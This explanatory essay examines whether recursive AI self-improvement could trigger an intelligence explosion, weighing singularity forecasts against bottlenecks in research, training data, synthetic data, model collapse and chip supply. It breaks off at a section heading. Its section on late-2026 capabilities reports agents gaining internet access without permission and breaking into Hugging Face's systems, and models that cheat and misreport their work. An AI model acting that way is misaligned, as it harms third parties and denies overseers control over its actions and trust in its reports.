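# Practical limits on current AI, compared with expectations of a singularity

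## The expectation of runaway self-improvement, and what could limit it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more to the next round. Some researchers expect this loop to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI itself drives very rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough sense of the speed, with advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

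The older name for such an event is "the singularity", a term writers use in several ways. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a loose sense, in which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee the consequences, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time. He prefers a moderate sense between the two, in which machines design better machines, those machines do the same, and machines come to far surpass human intelligence, whether or not their speed and intelligence become infinite.

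### From Good to *AI 2027*

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought someone would more likely than not build it in the twentieth century.

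That date has passed, but Good's argument does not depend on it. It does depend on his unstated assumption that building a better machine requires only design. If it also requires experiments, factories or new data, a more intelligent designer may still have to wait for them. Chalmers points to another assumption, that intelligence is a quantity by which different systems can be compared.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that progress would go much faster once minds greater than human were driving it, and that it would include the creation of still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons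 computed far more than most people supposed, the computers of the day fell short of the brain by as much as a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and the runaway would never begin.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil came to a similar expectation from the history of technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil argued that when one method of sustaining exponential growth, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, reaches its limit, another takes over. Kurzweil expected transistor shrinking to end by 2019 and counted it as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical devices,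 relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The four earlier transitions are decent evidence that engineers find replacements, but they don't guarantee that the next one will arrive on time. Kurzweil expected growth rates to stay finite, though growth would look nearly vertical to people living through it. In an interview with Science Friday about a 2024 book, Kurzweil still gave 2045 as the date of the singularity.

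Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, argued from the feedback loop itself in the blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), starting with compound interest. An investor who holds a fixed bond and doesn't reinvest the interest gains in a straight line, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns at a rate that depends on the size of the holding, dy/dt = my, so the holding grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). People have improved technology at a very roughly exponential rate with brains that stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought that this curve should not continue once the researching mind improves too. He expected that either improvements would stop yielding further improvements and the process would peter out, or it would go "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion. Anything gradual would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Yudkowsky accepted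 that physics sets limits, but thought they were too far above the human brain to change his prediction.

In the comments, one reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast growth from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could distrust quantitative forecasts and still rule out a six-month takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI). Yudkowsky answered that only a narrow band of all possible speeds would seem gradual to people. That is a fair point when nothing is known about the rate, but any actual estimate would override it, and the argument depends on such an estimate because m can take any value.

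*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent statement of the expectation, in the form of a month-by-month scenario. It follows a fictional company whose models do more and more of its research. The scenario measures their help with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027, when coding is fully automatic. By the end of that year, AI surpasses people at every task. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress. If compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment with models) keeps growing at its old pace, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress two and a half times as fast.

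The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, one member described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the team's models before publication, expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the specific predictions uncomfortably close to events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own assessment, found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at roughly 70–90%. The scenario has so far been only modestly too fast, but it places the steepest acceleration in 2027, and accurate predictions about the preceding period are little evidence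 that an intelligence explosion will follow.

### Three claims in one

Good's argument goes in a single step from machines that do research to a transformed world. That step combines at least three claims, each of which could be true without the next: that AI automates AI research, that progress then accelerates, and that the wider world changes quickly as a result.

The claim about automation has the most direct evidence. The argument for acceleration is that automation would greatly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimate that once models reach expert level, a single leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. The larger workforce would build better models, which would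 enlarge the workforce again. This cycle can be fast when the improvements are in software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

Even a huge automated workforce could speed up AI research less than expected. Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time, such as training runs. They judge the evidence on these frictions to be mixed but, on balance, consistent with an intelligence explosion.

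Chan and colleagues concede that even AI with superhuman abilities across the board might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. In their example, AI might design a vaccine very quickly, but people must still manufacture it, distribute it and administer it to each recipient. AI that improves at its present steady pace could also transform the economy over a longer period, without runaway self-improvement.

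### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers set up a training process that adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to predict what comes next in roughly an internet's worth of text, along with other data. After "Pleased to meet", for example, it should predict "you". To predict well across so much material, the network has to encode a great deal of knowledge. The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *AI 2027* puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, nearly seventy times as many.

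Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning (RL) then builds its skill at tasks by adjusting it towards attempts that score well. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the variant of RL behind much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, in which a computer checks each answer automatically. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Because the model generates its own attempts, this method relies less on human writing than pretraining does, but it needs tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. Salvaggio concludes that getting better at checkable tasks does not show that models are gaining whatever else self-improvement requires.

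Inference, which means running a finished model, uses compute whether the model is answering a customer or working on its successor.

Making a better model requires data, compute and better methods. Compute requires chips, electricity, buildings and money. Better methods require research labour, human or automated, and compute for experiments. The same chips have to be shared among training, experiments, generating new training data and inference, so a company that runs a million automated researchers has less compute left for the experiments they propose.

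### What models can do in late 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. They complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Chan and colleagues report that models have beaten human experts on a safety research problem, and in some settings predict better than people which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline devised ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. About 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, assigned to separate security tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Models still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misreport their work, and GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers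 can solve. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents given the research questions of unpublished conference papers handled the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed.

### Four kinds of limit

People who say that something "limits" AI may mean quite different things, with different consequences for an explosion.

A hard ceiling is a level that no amount of effort can exceed. The strict mathematical singularity shows why one must exist. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, but he also doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limit, so the dispute is about how high the ceiling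 is. A ceiling limits how far progress goes but does not slow it until the end. In a worked case from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves every year and only five to ten halvings remain. Research at 100 times the normal speed would use them up in 18 to 37 days and then stall, with the cost down by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000.

An input that grows too slowly limits progress earlier, by holding down its rate. According to Chan and colleagues, internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Research effort can also grow too slowly. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required ever more researchers because the easy discoveries were made first. A shortage matters less when the scarce input has substitutes, and training a model on its own attempts, once they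 have been checked, already partly substitutes for human text.

A one-off delay would postpone a singularity but would not change what follows. A war that set technology back would be one example, if research later resumed as before. Forecasters who miss a date have often overlooked such a delay, so a missed date is weak evidence against the underlying argument.

A bottleneck is an input or step that holds back the whole process however much the others improve. Some delays become bottlenecks because they recur. Training runs can take three months or more, and if every generation needed a new three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, however good the researchers were. Toby Ord's essay *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that growth cannot approach infinity in finite time unless the time needed for each cycle of self-improvement shrinks towards zero.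 Growth could still be very fast, since each generation could be a large step. The *AI 2027* forecasters have since added retraining time to their model, which lowered the odds of a very fast takeoff. One of them also allows a 25% chance that unknown steps of this kind impose a minimum of six months.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a bottleneck costs. Take a job that lasts one unit of time. A share p of the work becomes s times faster and now lasts p/s. The rest, 1 − p, lasts as long as before. The overall speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

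speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is only about 9 times faster. The work that AI didn't speed up now takes more than 90% of the time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 10 times faster.

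| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share becomes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*AI 2027* assumes that research speeds up far less than coding does. In March 2027, its fictional company runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Amdahl's law would give the same figure if coding had been three-quarters of the work and now took no time. The scenario partly attributes the limited speedup to diminishing returns from extra coders, so the match is only an illustration.

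The table also supports the optimists. If AI is 100 times faster at the tasks it does, raising its share of the work from 90% to 99% increases the overall speed-up from 9 times to 50 times, so automating the last few tasks can matter more than all the progress before them. The formula also treats the list of steps as fixed, but researchers can change it. They can learn from smaller experiments, or keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. It is still unknown how far either substitution can go.

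## Training data and how much models need

An AI company can hold trillions of words and still lack the data it needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A company short on quantity needs more of a kind of material it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A company short on quality has examples of a skill, but few of the skill done well. A company short on coverage has no examples of the skill at all. It might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but no record of the steps an analyst took to build one, and another trillion web pages would probably not supply that record.

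### The Chinchilla rule

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 English words each. They measure a model's size in parameters, its adjustable numbers. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each to find the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of compute. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On a wide range of tests, it beat Gopher, an earlier model that used the same compute with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data.

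The rule comes from an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The A term shrinks as the model grows, and the B term as the data grows. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so total compute is C = 6ND. Minimising L for a fixed C gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with scale because α and β are about equal. The ratio is then (B/A)^(1/α), which is about 20 if α is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A.

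Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives the number of tokens for any amount of compute:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, five times the *AI 2027* estimate for GPT-4, needs about 18 trillion tokens and 0.9 trillion parameters. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens and 41 trillion parameters. The larger run uses 2,000 times as much compute but only 45 times as much data, because the model grows as well.

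The best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites research in which better data lowered it. Many developers go far above 20 because a smaller model costs less to run, and a company with many users will accept less efficient training in exchange. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives one or two tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and about 1,900 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, so it was trained on about 650 tokens per active parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with the same compute would train on fewer than six trillion tokens.

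This practice, called overtraining, uses up text faster. For a fixed amount of compute, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared demand with the supply of public text written by people. Their estimates, updated in 2024, use the number of pages in Google's index and the average length of a page to put the supply at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to use, but estimated that training on the same text more than once could be worth up to five times the original amount. The two corrections roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

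| Compute of the run | Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed | Compared with the effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 20 | 18 trillion | 5% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 20 | 820 trillion | 2 times |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 100 | 1,800 trillion | 4.6 times |

The smaller run fits easily within the stock, and the larger one doesn't fit at all.

In 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use up the effective stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Fivefold overtraining would make this happen a year earlier. Private messages and closed social media platforms might raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but at that rate of growth they would delay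 exhaustion by only about a year and a half, even if users and courts allowed companies to train on them.

Published training sets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought them to nearly 60 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek reports a little over half that, and the chipmaker NVIDIA used 25 trillion for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). OpenAI and Google did not disclose the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the largest training sets may be bigger than those published. Forethought judges that a shortage of good internet text held back pretraining in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. Villalobos and colleagues had thought that human text could not sustain growth beyond the decade, but that synthetic data and more efficient methods would probably get round the shortage.

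### Synthetic data

The easiest way to get more out of a limited amount of text is to train on it more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but the gains fade quickly after that. Developers can get still more from the text by combining several models and using training methods that discourage memorisation.

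Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Often the model rewrites an existing web page, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), mostly by rephrasing web pages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which such rephrasing made pretraining about three times faster.

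Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether a model trained on another model's writing can outperform it. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture in which 32% of the tokens were rewrites by a small model, SmolLM2. The new model used about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, yet it predicted text better on 10 of 16 collections. Its average over all 16 was slightly worse, mainly because SmolLM2 had been trained on much better computer code.

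Their other experiment is closer to self-improvement. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on this text alone got worse after three passes. They then had a model of the same size, trained on the same text, rewrite it for a successor. The successor did better than the best model trained only on the original text, and the same was true at every smaller size they tried. So a model can produce data that makes a better model, at least once and at small scale. Rewriting can make a fact easier to learn, but it can't add facts that are in neither the original text nor the model that rewrites it.

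*It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic data. A team led from the French company Pleias turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning to train them. One model with about 600 million parameters came within five percentage points of a similar-sized Qwen model on multiple-choice tests and within one point on open-ended questions, although Qwen had trained on hundreds of times as much text. The new models did noticeably worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The models that wrote the training text had also learned from a leading AI system, so some of the apparent reduction in training text depended on text that other developers had already used.

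Synthetic data can also fill a gap in coverage. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that adding synthetic legal material to one model's pretraining raised its average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7.

### Model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data. Errors build up because each generation sees only a finite sample of its predecessor's output, no network can represent the original data perfectly, and training doesn't find the best possible version of the network.

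Sampling error alone is enough to make models lose information when they are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose that one document in a thousand concerns a rare disease, and that each new model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns of the disease and cannot pass it on. Rare material therefore disappears first, and later generations produce an ever narrower range of text.

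Whether collapse happens depends largely on what developers do with the original human data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data entirely replaces real data in each generation. Keeping even 1% of the real data changes the outcome. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes other researchers' finding that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. The experiments by Roberts and colleagues had this safeguard because every rewrite began from a human document.

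*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This conflicts less than it seems to with more reassuring results, because researchers use "collapse" both for models that decay into uselessness and for models that merely stop improving. Developers can avoid decay by keeping their human data, but a stall alone would prevent runaway self-improvement.

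Checking the synthetic data helps, but how much depends on the checker. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the examples that passed a check made much better training data than the unchecked set, and sometimes better than the full human-written set. *Grounded Scaling* argues that in the long run a model converges on the standard its checker applies, including the checker's mistakes. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker with a partial view of the world can cause collapse by itself, because it discards good examples from outside that view. Computers can check a proof or a program almost perfectly, but there is no comparable checker for a business strategy.

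### Experts and practice environments

RL needs a different kind of data, which comes from environments. An environment is software that gives a model tasks and scores its attempts. Some environments are replicas of websites such as Airbnb, and others contain a file system or a large program for the model to rebuild. Although a single environment can yield a lot of training material, someone has to build it first.

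AI companies also pay specialists to demonstrate their work. According to press reports that Forethought cites, more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models for OpenAI's Project Mercury at about $150 an hour. Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, reportedly had revenue of roughly $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and its competitor Surge AI about $1 billion. These revenues overstate spending on expert work for the leading models, because they include the two firms' margins, less skilled labour and sales to other customers. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. It also mentions guesses that making data internally takes around 20% of the companies' compute.

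Paying people to write is too expensive a way to increase the quantity of training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Spending can improve the data's quality and coverage, but slowly. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. It describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single observed failure. Peter McIntyre, who runs another such company, told Transformer that the supply of experts limits how fast it can work. For example, building environments that train models to resist malicious instructions requires experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few of them. "If you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop,"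 McIntyre said.

### Learning from fewer examples

People need far less data than models do. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. If a model trains on 32 trillion tokens, that means a person processes between 32 million and 320 million. Transformer notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the human brain.

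*Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that humans show much greater sample efficiency is possible. A data shortage would then slow AI companies only until they invented methods that need less data. This is a good reason to think that data is not a hard limit, but it doesn't show how long inventing such methods would take. Forethought concedes that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far.

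A deployed model doesn't normally keep learning, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Through in-context learning, it can use new information in its context, which is the text it takes into account at one time (up to a million tokens for DeepSeek's V4 models). When the conversation ends, the model keeps none of this information unless other software has saved notes for it. A company could continue to adjust the parameters while people use the model, but training on new material tends to damage older skills, and with current methods models learn little from a handful of experiences. The company would also have to test the altered model again for safety.

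Continual learning is the ability to learn on the job, as a new employee does. Forethought describes several ways AI might gain it. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training does, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over such long periods. Matching human learning may require models that store new knowledge as internal "thoughts" instead of words, and perhaps a change as large as the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A model could also turn a little real experience into a large amount of synthetic practice and train on that. Reed doubts that automated researchers could perfect any such method in isolation, because they would lack a varied set of real problems on which to compare methods.

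### Why Forethought expects a delay and not a stop

Forethought's essay concerns a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms and data while the supply of compute stays about the same. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay its start. Written records of programming are abundant, but there is much less data on skills such as choosing which experiment to run. If RL continues to teach narrow skills that don't carry over to other tasks, companies may have to build training environments for most parts of AI research.

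Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of training data to matter much once an intelligence explosion has begun. Better software lets models reach the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought expects more trouble from the data's quality and coverage.

Forethought calls the limit on data quality the human-quality ceiling. Companies have improved their data by removing bad text and paying increasingly skilled people to provide examples, but both methods rely on skill that people already have. Once AI surpasses the best experts, people can't provide better examples. AI would have to produce them itself, by thinking about each one for a long time or by setting itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The ceiling isn't absolute, since RL already produces some data above the human level, but progress beyond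 it should be harder.

Training data contains little about newly invented techniques, which creates a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, rather than from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a handful of AI-written papers won't be enough because models learn poorly from few examples. AI that matched human researchers on the old techniques could fall behind them again on its own inventions. Companies could reduce this problem by having AI generate millions of examples of new techniques in use, or by improving sample efficiency, but either would take time and compute.

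Forethought argues that neither problem would prevent acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months, and the next step, to superintelligence, one month. If data problems make both steps 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second step is still much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

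The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the handicap staying about constant. In this example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the first and second steps to cancel the acceleration. That could happen if work became much harder to check the further it rose above human understanding. The evidence for a constant handicap is thin, since nobody has seen AI progress far beyond the human level in a field without clear answers. One reader of the essay raised a different objection, that good judgement about research has to keep up with a constantly changing field, so AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before an intelligence explosion can begin.

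### Reed's objection

Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, agrees that AI may automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in every other field would soon follow. Reed argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies have no practice material for most kinds of work. Programming is unusual because the text people left behind is the work itself, while for most other work the internet holds descriptions and advice. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive records, step by step, how founders raise money from investors. Learning from the advice alone would be like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency, which lets a model learn more from each example, would not help with work for which there are no examples.

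Reed also doubts that AI could simulate the missing practice. Without knowledge of the real task, it could not tell whether a simulation was accurate, and some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until they choose. An isolated AI might therefore keep raising its test scores without becoming more useful. Even in programming, Reed notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test.

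Forethought replies that a trained model differs from a method of learning. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people also use it for physics. AI researchers could develop a learning method on mathematics and programming, test it on something very different, such as a computer game or an accounting system, and repeat until it worked everywhere. The resulting AI would still need real data to learn real jobs, but not much. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience.

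These examples support the view that learning methods transfer, but they are weaker evidence about speed. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play at computer speed and the result of every game was clear. Transformer contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose developers followed a similar approach but took decades because safety and practical constraints slowed each round of learning. Work with machines and materials raises the same difficulty.

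Reed and Forethought therefore disagree mostly about how long the process would take. Forethought thinks AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion. Reed told Transformer that many small delays could add several years. Some of the data would also have to come from companies that regard it as their main advantage. Forethought expects most of them to sell or license it, but admits some may refuse.

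### How much past progress came from data

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually extrapolate the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that this name is misleading because most of the progress comes from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributed nearly all the difference to a larger training set that was much closer to the skills developers test. He offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

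For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, a team trained small models on each combination of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The team then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newest recipe made it 3.7 times more efficient.

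That supports Millidge, but only for small models. They have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful selection of text, whereas some changes to a model's design help only at large scale. In his review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI concludes that better data and a few scale-dependent changes have both contributed substantially to the measured gain, but he is not convinced that either explains all of it.

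If Millidge is even partly right, the forecasts need correcting. The text collections in the experiment were mostly better selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve a selection only so far. Past progress would then have depended on human work that later progress can't draw on in the same way. Forethought accepts that explosion forecasts, including its own author's, have been too aggressive if better data becomes much harder to make. It also points out that data in many areas has been approaching expert level for some time, apparently without a slowdown.

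Millidge was more sceptical, arguing that if companies must pay experts to cover one skill after another, their models probably still lack something central to general learning. He doubted that this method would suddenly lead to superintelligence. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said of the Patel experiment that choosing better training text is largely a matter of trying many selections and measuring the results, which automated researchers should do well. This work could go much faster once AI takes it over, for as long as there is better text to find or make. The Patel experiment did not include synthetic data. The runs by Roberts and colleagues did, but they stopped at 10^22 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4.

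## Chips and the supply of computing power

A company with enough data still needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs about half of them, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest, but nearly all of these companies depend on the same few suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), production grows only as fast as the slowest part of the supply chain.

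### From design to data centre

Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The finished design is a set of files describing the chip's physical layout. Most designers own no factories, so they send these files to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

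TSMC starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. It prints circuits on the wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can draw features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes these machines. TSMC then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.

A logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and delivers it to the die quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. The buyer then has to install the chip. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that this took about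 three months, but it had cut the time to weeks by the end of that year.

| Component | Who can make it | Share used by the four largest US designers in 2025 | Growth in supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic dies | Mostly TSMC | About 12% | 8% a year for all TSMC wafers, 2014–2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | Sales value nearly doubled in 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Over 90% | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |

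Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded, and by the end of 2025 it could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, about five times as many as two years earlier. That eased the packaging shortage, but memory then became the main bottleneck. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300, for example, carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. By May 2026, all three memory makers had sold essentially everything they could produce, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027, so memory is probably still the main bottleneck in late 2026.

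Logic dies are likely to become a more serious bottleneck next, because Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process and AI is taking a growing share of the most advanced wafers. So far, AI companies have gotten more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. They can't do the same for memory and packaging, because they already buy almost all of the supply.

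Capacity takes longest to add where it requires new factories. Even a packaging plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, and wafer capacity has historically grown much more slowly than packaging capacity has recently. Although TSMC is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany, most of its factories are in Taiwan, where a war or major earthquake could interrupt most of the world's supply of new AI chips, causing a one-off delay.

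### The stock of chips and new sales

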